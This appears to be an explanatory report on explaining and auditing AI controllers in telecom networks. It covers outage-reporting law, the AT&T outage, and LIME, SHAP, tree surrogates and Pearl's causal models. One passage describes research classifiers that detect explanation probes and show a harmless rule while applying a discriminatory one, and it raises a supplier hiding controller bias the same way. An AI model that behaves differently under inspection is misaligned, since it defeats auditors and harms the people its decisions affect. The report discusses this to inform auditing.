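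ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has sorted telecoms incidents into four types of root cause: system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions. An automated decision could fall under either of the first two, so the role of AI could be missing from a regulator's statistics. Amazon and its employees disagreed over much the same distinction after the Kiro outage.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required a first notification within two hours for many large outages and a final report within 30 days. Its reporting system distinguishes the direct cause, the immediate event that produced the outage, from the root cause, the underlying reason it happened. The usual threshold is an outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user-minutes. A cell with 1,000 customers that failed completely for an hour would lose only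 60,000 user-minutes, so the slow hour in the running example would fall far below the threshold.

In the UK, operators must tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, about security compromises that significantly affect a network. The legal definition of a compromise includes anything that harms the network's availability or performance. A bad automated decision could therefore be reportable even if no attacker was involved.

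### The AT&T outage of February 2024

The FCC's published investigation of an AT&T outage gives a good idea of what a regulator accepts as a causal account. At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee put new, wrongly configured equipment into the live network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later the network entered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to stop a fault from spreading, and disconnected every device. AT&T reversed the change within about two hours, but so many phones then tried to register again that they overwhelmed its systems. Full service took at least 12 hours to return. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls, as well as over 25,000 calls to 911.

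The FCC identified several causes besides the configuration error. AT&T's procedures required a second person to review the change, and the FCC found that an adequate review should have prevented the error. It also blamed poor testing, weak controls on changes to the core network, and registration systems that could not handle the load. Some of these failures help explain why the outage happened, and others why it was so large or lasted so long.

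The claim about peer review is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. The FCC supported it with the timeline and AT&T's procedures. It did not need a formal causal model, and its account does not depend on what the employee was thinking. The argument works because the sequence was clear and the effect was very large. A single slow hour in one cell is harder to explain this way, because the hour might have been slow anyway.

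Nobody designed the new equipment as a safety component, but its misconfiguration stopped thousands of people from reaching 911. A court with this outage in mind might read the AI Act's test about the consequences of failure more broadly than the Commission's draft does.

### What regulators have said about AI in networks

The EU's Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks of AI systems in general. The Commission's examples suggest that it sees most AI in networks as a way to improve service, with little direct bearing on safety.

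Ofcom's approach is technology-neutral. Companies generally don't need its permission to use AI, but they remain responsible for keeping their networks secure and available. In its 2024 plan for AI, Ofcom's main concern about network security was that attackers could use AI to write better malware or find weaknesses, which is a separate issue from whether an engineer can understand a controller.

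### Whether the law requires causal explanation

None of these laws gives regulators a general right to a model's reasons for each decision. Articles 13 and 14 come closest, because both concern interpreting the output. If an engineer needs the reasons for a recommendation to tell whether it is sensible, a system that gives none is arguably not transparent enough under these articles. This reading is reasonable for difficult cases that a controller passes to an engineer, but less convincing for a fire alarm, where the engineer mostly needs to know how often it is wrong and what to do when it goes off. The missing standards may settle some of this.

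Even on the broader reading, the explanation would cover why the system produced an output, not what the output did to the network. The AI Act addresses those effects mainly in Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so most network controllers would again fall outside it.

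The AI Act therefore contains no general requirement for causal explanations of network decisions. The outage laws require a causal account only for large incidents, and they let the operator choose the method.

The model's reasoning could still matter in an outage report. Suppose a trained controller puts carriers to sleep across a city during a festival and the network fails. The log would show that the sleep commands preceded the failure, and engineers might establish that they directly caused it. But the controller might have issued them because a faulty sensor reported no traffic, or because its training data contained no festivals. The operator would have to find out why, because it would replace the sensor in the first case and retrain the controller in the second.

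## Post-hoc explanation: what the methods compute and where they mislead

To find out why the trained controller went wrong at the festival, engineers would usually need a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method explains the model's output afterwards without changing the model. The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input, or feature, a number for its share in the output. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes.

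The running example is small enough to try these methods by hand. Suppose the operator has trained a model to predict delay violations from the cell's load and the state of its second carrier, and the model has learned the percentages in the log exactly. At high load, it predicts a 40% chance of a violation with the carrier asleep and 20% with it awake. At low load, it predicts 4% and 2%. The customer complained about a high-load hour with the carrier asleep, so the model's prediction for that hour is 40%, while its average prediction over all 1,000 cell-hours is 13.8%. The model has only four possible outputs, so it is easy to see what each explanation leaves out.

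### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces a complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, such as the same hour with less traffic.
2. Run the complex model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
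4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear equation with few inputs, to the weighted results.
5. Report the coefficients of that equation as the attributions.

Guo (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, applies the method to wireless networks and describes it as a trade-off between error and complexity:

ξ(x) = arg min over g of [ L(f, g, Σₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, g is a candidate simple model, L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood Σₓ of the case x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is.

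In the example there are only three altered copies. Suppose the original hour has a weight of 1, the two copies with one change have ½ each, and the copy with both changes has ¼. The best-fitting equation starts at −6%, adds 30 points if load is high and adds 14 if the carrier is asleep. LIME would therefore attribute 30 points to load and 14 to sleep. For the original hour the equation gives 38%, which is close to 40%. For a quiet cell with the carrier awake it gives an impossible −6%, but the equation is meant to be accurate only near the original hour.

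A more serious problem is that someone has to choose how much less weight to give altered copies that are further from the original case, and the attributions depend on that choice. If all four cases have equal weight, the attributions are 27 for load and 11 for sleep. As the weight of the altered copies shrinks towards zero, they approach 36 and 20. Two engineers could therefore get 11 and nearly 20 points for the sleeping carrier from the same model and the same hour without either making a mistake.

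### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is more popular than LIME. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reports over 6 million downloads of SHAP's Python package in 30 days, against about 350,000 for LIME. SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. It treats the inputs as the players, and the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction as the payoff.

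The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes as each is revealed, and averages the changes over every possible order. For input i:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, S is any subset that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half.

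A model can't run with an input missing, so the method has to fill it in with values from the data. It can do this in two ways, which give different results.

| Known inputs | Expected prediction, independent filling | Expected prediction, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Sleep state only | 22% | 11.2% |
| Load only | 30% | 24% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

Independent filling draws the missing value from the whole log, regardless of what is already known. Half of all cell-hours have low load, so knowing only that the carrier was asleep gives (4 + 40) / 2 = 22%. Knowing only that load was high gives (40 + 20) / 2 = 30%. The attributions are then:

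- Sleep: ½ × [(22 − 13.8) + (40 − 30)] = ½ × (8.2 + 10) = 9.1 points
- Load: ½ × [(30 − 13.8) + (40 − 22)] = ½ × (16.2 + 18) = 17.1 points

Conditional filling draws only from cell-hours that match what is known. Of the 500 with a sleeping carrier, 400 had low load, so the expected prediction is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2%. Of the 500 with high load, 100 had a sleeping carrier, which gives 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24%. Now the attributions are:

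- Sleep: ½ × [(11.2 − 13.8) + (40 − 24)] = ½ × (−2.6 + 16) = 6.7 points
- Load: ½ × [(24 − 13.8) + (40 − 11.2)] = ½ × (10.2 + 28.8) = 19.5 points

Both pairs add up to 26.2 points, the gap between 40% and 13.8%. This property, called completeness, makes the numbers look like a full account of the prediction. The pairs differ because of the −2.6. Learning only that a carrier was asleep lowers the expected prediction, because the controller mostly puts carriers to sleep in quiet cells.

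Conditional filling can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a second model uses only load and predicts 24% when it is high and 3.6% when it is low. For the same hour, conditional filling attributes −3.1 points to the sleeping carrier, while independent filling correctly gives zero. Independent filling is therefore better for finding out which inputs a model uses. But it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as heavy traffic with no phones connected, where the output may be nonsense. Causal variants of Shapley values fill the gaps using assumptions about what causes what.

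If the engineer changed "asleep" to "awake" and ran the model again, the prediction would fall by 20 points. Neither 9.1 nor 6.7 equals this drop because SHAP averages it with other comparisons, some of them about hours quite unlike this one.

The number of subsets doubles with every input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, so the software normally estimates the values from a sample. This growth is a particular problem for predictors that use a long series of measurements, since every past hour may count as a separate set of inputs. Fentazi and Ksentini add that such attributions tend not to separate which measurement mattered from when it mattered.

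### Surrogate decision trees

LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time, whereas a surrogate decision tree approximates the whole model with a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. To build one, an analyst runs the model on many cases and trains the tree to reproduce its outputs, including the model's mistakes. The usual test is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the model give the same output.

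Suppose the operator's software raises an alert whenever the predicted chance of a violation is 30% or more, which happens only in the 100 high-load hours with a sleeping carrier. A tree that splits first on load and then on sleep state reproduces these alerts exactly. But analysts usually prune trees to make them readable. If this tree were pruned to the load split alone, both branches would end in "no alert", because most high-load hours produce none. The pruned tree would have 90% fidelity but would be wrong about every alert, including the one for the customer's hour. Engineers mostly see unusual cases, so they should ask for fidelity on those cases as well as overall.

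### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a model's inputs that would alter its output. Formally, for a model f and an input x, it is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). For a complicated model, software has to search for x′.

In the example, changing the carrier to awake lowers the prediction to 20%, and changing the load to low lowers it to 4%. Either one cancels the alert. Both alter a single input, so which change counts as smaller depends on how the designer measures distance. The engineer can wake a carrier but can't control how much data customers use, so it makes sense to search only among inputs that somebody can change.

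Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation is easy to check by running the model on the changed inputs. But this confirms only what the model would have predicted, not whether the network would really have given the customer faster service that hour with the carrier awake.

### Tools built for networks

Several research groups have adapted these methods to network controllers. Meng, Wang and colleagues introduced Metis, which converts a neural-network controller into a decision tree, in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019). They tested it mainly on Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning controller that picks the picture quality for each few-second segment of a video stream.

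Metis trains the tree on the neural network's decisions. A small error early in a video can lead the tree into situations the network would never reach, so the network takes over at that point and the tree is trained on what the network does next. Metis also gives more weight to situations where a bad choice would greatly reduce the reward, for example requesting a large piece of video when the buffer is nearly empty. The probability of picking a situation s for training is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the network's expected reward in s and the reward after the worst action. The resulting tree had up to 1,000 leaves. Pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%.

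The top of the tree split on the quality of the previous piece of video, which existing methods had not done. Meng and colleagues then connected this input directly to Pensieve's final layer, and the retrained version gave viewers a 5.1% better experience on average. This is better evidence than there is for most explanation tools, because the explanation led to a change that worked. But it doesn't establish that the tree was faithful in detail, because the previous quality setting might be a useful input regardless of how Pensieve had been using it.

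Metis uses a different method for controllers that plan routes across a whole network. It scores every pairing of a route and a link from 0 to 1, and searches for a small set of pairings that keeps the routing decisions almost unchanged. In the five highest-scoring cases, the critical link put traffic on a shorter or less congested path. Network engineers would expect this, so the result is reassuring but adds little to what they already know.

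*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a method that builds trees for any kind of model. Trustee repeatedly trains trees on random samples of the data, adds examples that they got wrong, and keeps the most faithful tree from each batch. It then prunes each tree it kept to the few branches that cover the most cases, and outputs the one that agrees most often with the rest. This last step matters because a tree that changes with every sample probably reflects the sample more than the model.

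Trustee is meant to find flaws in models, especially shortcuts, which are patterns that work in the training data but have little to do with the task. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four models that researchers trained to tell attacks from ordinary traffic. Trustee's trees for all four had the same top section, which relied on a field called time to live (TTL). Every router that forwards a packet reduces its TTL by one, so the field partly reveals how far away the sender is. The researchers inspected the campus network where they had collected the data and found that nearly all the machines producing ordinary traffic had the same TTL, so the models had learned the network's layout. After the team collected new data, the trees exposed another apparent shortcut, based on a field for how much data a machine is ready to receive. The obvious shortcuts disappeared only in the third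 round of data collection.

LIME and SHAP also pointed to TTL, but the researchers considered that evidence insufficient to prove a shortcut. The tree showed that the models relied on TTL, but people had to examine the network to find out why TTL separated the two classes. Jacobs and colleagues likewise say that Trustee needs an expert to interpret its results. They add that finding a flaw shows that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Researchers have since looked for shortcuts in encrypted traffic, as in *Bias in the Shadows* (2026).

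Controllers that act repeatedly are harder to explain, because the reason for an action may lie in its later effects. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable software components that third-party programs can control. EXPLORA draws a graph linking each action of a reinforcement-learning agent to the network conditions around it, so an engineer can see, for example, what usually happens to traffic after the agent changes a setting. The paper reports tests on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. According to Fentazi and Ksentini, EXPLORA can also change the agent's actions while it runs. It is then part of the controller, so an error in the explanation could affect customers directly.

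*CrystalBox* (2023) explains an action by its expected future rewards, broken down by type. For the sleeping carrier, the explanation might show an expected gain of 3 from saved energy and an expected loss of 1 from delay over the next few hours. The forecast covers only what the reward includes, so it will omit crowding in neighbouring cells if the designer left that out of the reward.

AIChronoLens (2024) helps explain models that predict mobile traffic from past measurements. SHAP can show, for example, that a model relied on the measurement from three hours ago, but not whether it was reacting to a peak, a steady rise or a repeating pattern. AIChronoLens links the attributions to the shape of the series. It rescales each measurement to between −1 and 1, treats it as the cosine of an angle θ, and fills a grid with cos(θᵢ + θⱼ) for every pair of times i and j. Different shapes produce different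 patterns in the grid. Fentazi and Ksentini point out that the results are for people to read in later audits, so the tool doesn't help a running controller.

### Explanations in the language of engineers

Even a faithful tree can be unreadable. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) used Trustee to explain Gelato, another video-quality controller, and got a tree with 195 decision points. Pruning left 61, and the explanation of one decision passed through seven of them, with conditions such as a buffer value below 0.91.

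Agua explains a controller's decisions with concepts such as "volatile network throughput" or "rapidly depleting buffer". A language model proposes a list of concepts from a survey of the field, and an expert can edit the list. The language model then describes sample inputs in words, and Agua compares these descriptions with the concepts to produce training labels. Agua then trains one function that turns the controller's internal state into concept scores, and a linear function that turns those scores into the controller's output. The weights in the linear function are the explanation.

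In one case, Gelato chose low picture quality although the buffer was recovering, which might puzzle an engineer. Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation". The inputs were consistent with this, since the time to deliver each two-second piece of video had risen from one second to three before falling back to two. Agua could also show which concepts would have favoured medium quality. An engineer can understand such an explanation far more quickly than seven numerical conditions.

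Agua's concepts came from a language model and a survey paper, so the Gelato controller may not represent anything like them internally. *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer et al., 2026) tested this by calculating how much of the variation in each model's internal state the concepts could account for.

| Task | Fidelity of Trustee's pruned tree | Fidelity of Agua | Internal variation covered by Agua's concepts |
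|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 94.9% | 98.3% | 13.3% |
| Congestion control | 23.5% | 93.6% | 8.7% |
| Detecting denial-of-service attacks | 97.7% | 100% | 12.7% |

Agua is probably better than the last column suggests. The internal states had about 3,000 dimensions, and eight or sixteen concepts can't cover much of that. When Niedermayer and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation, the concepts fully covered directions that held about 76% of the variation for congestion control and around 60% for the other two tasks. Variation is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a direction that barely varies could still determine the output. Still, the comparison shows that a surrogate can reproduce nearly all of a model's outputs while leaving much of its internal state unexplained. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*,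 argue from work on image models that simplifying an explanation to make it readable inevitably makes it somewhat less faithful.

A language model can also make explanations readable by putting SHAP values into words. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* for a model that predicts the error rate of a proposed route through an optical network. They also gave the language model SHAP's interaction values, which show how inputs work together. In the running example, sleep adds 20 points at high load but only 2 at low load. Ordinary SHAP values don't show this difference because they divide the extra 18 points between the two inputs.

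Two experts rated written explanations of 40 predictions. With the interaction values and a more structured prompt, average usefulness rose from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5. The share of correct explanations rose from 96.3% to 97.5%, but with 80 ratings per version, this is a difference of one rating. "Correct" here means true to the SHAP values, so a correct explanation will still mislead if those values are misleading.

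### When explanations disagree

The methods in the running example gave the sleeping carrier 14 points (LIME), 9.1 points (SHAP with independent filling) and 6.7 points (SHAP with conditional filling). Most practitioners wouldn't call this a disagreement, because all three results rank load first and give both inputs a positive sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 thought the values from different methods were not comparable. They cared more about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

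Real models have more inputs, so their explanations have more room to conflict. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often met explanations that disagreed in ways that mattered to them. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues drew on such accounts to define six measures of agreement between explanations. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three inputs in common score 0.6. Krishna and colleagues found frequent disagreement across four datasets and several types of model.

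They also asked 24 data scientists what they do when explainers disagree. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples are small and the interviewees all worked for American technology and finance companies, but there is little reason to expect network engineers to do better. Fentazi and Ksentini cite a 2025 study of network intrusion detection software by Dietz and colleagues as evidence that explainers can disagree about the same input there too.

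LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be accurate, because they describe different things. LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input, while SHAP compares the model's prediction for that input with its average prediction. An engineer who sees a single bar chart labelled "importance" may misread it as the answer to a question the method doesn't address.

### Limits that better software won't remove

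Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some of these misreadings are unavoidable. For example, suppose a model's only input is load, on a scale from 0 to 100, and it predicts 40% at a load of 90 and 13.8% on average. SHAP must attribute the 26.2-point difference to load, whatever the model does at other values. Lowering load from 90 to 85 might reduce the prediction in one such model and raise it in another. The attribution would be the same for both, so the engineer can't use it to tell which model this is.

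The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers any attribution method that is complete, as SHAP is, and linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. When models can be as flexible as neural networks, using these attributions to infer how a model responds to a change in an input can be no better than guessing. This worst-case result shows that the attributions alone don't guarantee a correct inference, but not that SHAP usually fails on ordinary traffic predictors. An engineer who wants to know how the model responds can change the input and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues found can beat more elaborate methods.

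A model's builder can also deliberately make LIME and common versions of SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that first checked whether an input looked real. The classifiers applied a discriminatory rule, such as deciding by race, to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to those that looked artificial. The explanations often reported the harmless rule.

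An equipment supplier could use the same trick to hide that its controller favours the supplier's own base stations. There is no sign that any supplier has done so, and sampling more realistic inputs would make the trick harder. But the possibility matters if an operator wants to use explanations as proof of good behaviour in a dispute with a supplier, because the supplier may have built both the controller and the explanation tool.

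### Consensus, tests and simpler models

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models so that their explanations would agree, by adding a penalty to the training objective for disagreement between two attribution methods. On a California housing dataset, agreement between those two methods about which of any two inputs mattered more rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and another method that the penalty did not cover rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

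The method may improve explanations by making the model closer to linear, and so simpler to explain. That would be a real gain, but Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong. The method also doesn't help an operator that has already bought its controller.

Analysts can also test faithfulness directly. In a deletion test, they replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output moves. In the running example, changing load moves the prediction by 36 points and changing the sleep state moves it by 20. All the attributions rank load above the sleep state, so they pass. However, replacing one input can create a case that never occurs, as independent filling can. Analysts can avoid this by retraining the model without those inputs, but then they are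 testing a different model, and Krishna and colleagues note that users of explanations often have no access to the original.

The most convincing tests of an explanation method use data for which the correct explanation is known in advance. Fentazi and Ksentini plan to insert known patterns into artificial traffic data, train a predictor on it and check whether the explanation recovers them. The analyst also needs to confirm that the predictor learned the inserted pattern, because it might have relied on something else. A method that passes on artificial data may still fail on a live network.

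Whether an expert finds an explanation sensible is a poor test of it, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong. The trees that relied on TTL were useful because they looked wrong. Guo defines an explainable prediction partly as one whose features and logic agree with human reasoning and experience. That agreement is reasonable to want from a model, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

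In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where. She also disputed that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose inputs already have clear meanings.

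Results from networks offer some support for this. On two systems, Metis's trees performed within 2% of the neural networks they copied, and operators could deploy the trees themselves, with up to 27 times less delay per decision. The tree would then be the controller, so its faithfulness would not be in doubt. *TSKAN* (2025) describes an interpretable-by-design model that predicts service quality from a series of measurements, and reports improved performance.

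Jacobs and colleagues reply that inherently interpretable models are generally impractical for network security because the patterns in traffic are too complex. The 23.5% fidelity of Trustee's pruned tree for congestion control suggests that some controllers are hard to reduce to a readable tree. But this low fidelity doesn't rule out an interpretable controller, since a tree trained directly for the task might behave differently from the neural network and still do well. A tree with 200 end points is only loosely interpretable, although an engineer could still follow any single decision through it.

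An operator could settle the question for its own sleep controller with fairly little effort by training a small decision tree alongside the neural network and comparing energy use and delay violations on the same cells. If the tree came within a percent or two, the opaque model would be hard to justify. The tree could still learn a bad rule. A tree trained on the campus traffic would probably have relied on TTL too, but anyone who read it could have seen that before it was deployed.

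## Causal models: association, intervention and counterfactual

An engineer who can follow every branch of a controller's decision tree still doesn't know whether the sleeping carrier caused the customer's slow hour. The answer depends on how the network works, so the engineer needs both the log and a causal model, which sets out what affects what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a widely used kind, the structural causal model, and divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

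| Level | Activity | Question about the second carrier | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How common are violations in hours when it is asleep? | 11.2% |
| Intervention | Doing | How common would they be if the operator made it sleep every hour? | 22% |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this slow hour have been fine if it had stayed awake? | Between 50% and 100% likely |

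### The model and its graph

As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, a structural causal model has four parts:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model accounts for;
- a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, written vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes in the model (its parents) and uᵢ for its background causes;
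- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

In the running example, V contains the load L, the state of the second carrier S, and D, which records whether the hour had a delay violation. The functions are:

L ← f₁(U₁)
S ← f₂(L, U₂)
D ← f₃(L, S, U₃)

U₁ covers whatever makes customers use more or less data, U₂ covers anything besides load that influences the controller, and U₃ covers everything else that can slow a cell down, such as radio interference. All the randomness in the model comes from these background variables. Once their values are set, the functions produce exactly one outcome.

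Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the arrow in each line to an assignment in a computer program, which computes the left side from the right, not the reverse. For example, waking a carrier may cut delay, but cutting delay by some other means doesn't wake the carrier.

A model's causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Here, arrows run from load to sleep, from load to delay, and from sleep to delay. Load is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows. An arrow only allows for an effect, which may be tiny, but a missing arrow rules one out. This graph has no arrow from sleep to load, so putting a carrier to sleep can't change how much data customers try to move. It also has no links between the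 background variables, which rules out any further common cause of sleep and delay.

### Association

In the log, violations are twice as common with the second carrier asleep as with it awake, both at low load (4% against 2%) and at high load (40% against 20%). Pooling the two load levels makes sleep appear protective, because violations occurred in 56 of the 500 cell-hours with the carrier asleep (11.2%) and 82 of the 500 with it awake (16.4%).

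Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because low-load hours make up 80% of the hours asleep but only 20% of the hours awake, so the overall comparison is largely between quiet cells and busy ones.

The 11.2% is still the best estimate of the chance of a violation if someone knows only that a carrier is asleep tonight and the controller works as it did before. It stops being reliable when someone changes how the controller decides. Pearl explains that a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change under new conditions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem). A bigger log wouldn't help, because different models can produce exactly the same log.

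### Intervention

Pearl writes do(S = asleep) for putting the carrier to sleep from outside, whatever the load. This replaces the function for S with the constant "asleep" and leaves the functions for load and delay unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from load to sleep. The share of violations in this altered model is P(D | do(S = asleep)).

No log exists from the altered model, but *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) shows how to calculate the answer from the original one. P denotes probabilities in the original model, and P* denotes those in the altered one.

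1. By definition, P(D | do(S = s)) = P*(D | S = s).
2. Splitting the hours by load gives Σₗ P*(D | S = s, L = l) × P*(L = l | S = s).
3. In the altered model load has no influence on sleep, so the carrier's state carries no information about load, and P*(L = l | S = s) = P*(L = l).
4. The functions for load and delay are the same in both models, so P*(L = l) = P(L = l) and P*(D | S = s, L = l) = P(D | S = s, L = l).

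Putting these together gives the adjustment formula:

P(D | do(S = s)) = Σₗ P(D | S = s, L = l) × P(L = l)

Everything on the right can be read off the log. Half of all cell-hours have low load, so:

- do(asleep): 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% = 22%
- do(awake): 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

Sleep therefore doubles violations. The 11.2% rate for hours asleep averages the same 4% and 40%, but weights them by how common each load level was in those hours. SHAP gave 22% with independent filling and 11.2% with conditional filling for the same reason.

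Dividing each violation count by the fraction of hours at that load in which the controller let carriers sleep also gives 22%. It did so in a fifth of busy hours, so each of the 40 violations in those hours counts as five, giving 200. It let them sleep in four fifths of quiet hours, so the 16 violations there count as 20. The total is 220 violations in 1,000 hours.

The engineer can use the same method to compare rules. The present controller produced 138 violations in 1,000 hours, with carriers asleep for 500 of them. If it instead put carriers to sleep in every low-load hour and never at high load, they would be asleep for the same 500 hours, but the expected number of violations would fall to 0.04 × 500 + 0.2 × 500 = 120. Forbidding sleep would lower it only slightly more, to 110, and would give up all the energy savings. So of the engineer's three options, tightening the conditions looks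 best. These are estimates from a fairly small log, and the doubling at low load rests partly on two violations.

### When the adjustment is valid

Adjusting for load works here because load is the only parent of sleep in the graph. In many cases the parents are unknown or unmeasured, and Pearl's *back-door criterion* can then be used to choose other variables to adjust for. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in either direction, that connects the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the action. Adjusting for a set of variables is enough if none of them is an effect of the action and together they block every back-door path. In the example, the only such path runs from sleep back to load and on to delay. Adjusting for load blocks it, so the engineer doesn't need to measure everything that affects delay.

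The rule against adjusting for effects of the action is easy to break in a network, where many KPIs respond to what the controller does. Suppose a different operator put carriers to sleep at random and logged the traffic each cell carried, which falls when a carrier sleeps. Suppose also that its log contained the same numbers. The arrow would now run from sleep to traffic, so the raw comparison, 11.2% against 16.4%, would be the right one, and sleep would be protective. Changing the direction of this one arrow reverses the conclusion, and an analyst cannot tell the direction from the numbers alone.

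Pearl warns that adjusting for more variables can add bias, even when they are measured before the action. This can happen when a variable has two separate causes. Two fair coins are independent, but once somebody reveals that at least one landed tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second. Similarly, if staff open trouble tickets both for sleeping carriers and for faulty links, an engineer who studied only the hours with a ticket would be misled. Every one of those hours with the carrier awake would have a faulty link, so keeping the carrier awake would appear to increase the risk of faults.

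A more worrying possibility is an unrecorded confounder. The controller may put a carrier to sleep in a busy hour because it forecast a quiet one, and a sudden surge of traffic can both make that forecast wrong and slow the cell. Suppose that sleep has no effect and that, at high load, violations occur in 60% of hours with a surge and 10% of hours without one. If 60 of the 100 busy hours with the carrier asleep had surges, those 100 hours would produce 36 + 4 = 40 violations. If 80 of the 400 busy hours with the carrier awake had surges, those 400 hours would produce 48 + 32 = 80 violations, and both totals would match the existing log.

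Recording the forecast would help, because adjusting for everything the controller reads blocks every path through its decision. This is easier with software than with doctors, because all of the software's inputs can be logged. But if the controller always makes the same decision from the same inputs, the log has no cases of the alternative decision to compare. If a fixed rule had never let a carrier sleep at high load, there would be no data from which to estimate the 40% used in the formula.

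A randomised trial avoids both problems. If the operator decides by coin toss which carriers sleep in busy hours, no arrow runs into sleep, and the raw percentages measure its effect directly. If load was the only confounder, the rates should be about 40% for sleeping carriers and 20% for those left awake. If surges explain the whole difference, the rate should be 24% in both groups.

### Counterfactual

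The adjustment formula gives results across many hours, but the customer complained about one past hour. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bet. A person is offered $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, says heads and loses. Saying tails instead has no effect on the chance of winning such bets in general, but it would have won the $10,000 on this toss.

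To apply a structural causal model to the slow hour, we consider the four ways the background variable U₃ can make an hour behave at high load. The log determines the combined share of hours for some of these behaviours, but not the individual shares, so the two models below both fit it.

| How the hour behaves | Share of high-load hours, model A | Share of high-load hours, model B |
|---|---|---|
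| Violation whether the carrier sleeps or not | 20% | 0% |
| Violation only if it sleeps | 20% | 40% |
| Violation only if it stays awake | 0% | 20% |
| No violation in either case | 60% | 40% |

In both models, 40% of busy hours have a violation when the carrier sleeps and 20% when it is awake. Pearl's method for a counterfactual has three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction:

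1. *Abduction* uses what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables. There was a violation with the carrier asleep, which leaves only hours of the "either way" and "only if it sleeps" types. In model A they are equally likely. In model B the hour must be of the type that goes wrong only if the carrier sleeps.
2. *Action* replaces the function for sleep with the constant "awake" and keeps the updated probabilities.
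3. *Prediction* works out delay in the altered model. In model A, the chance that the customer would have had no violation is 50%. In model B it is 100%.

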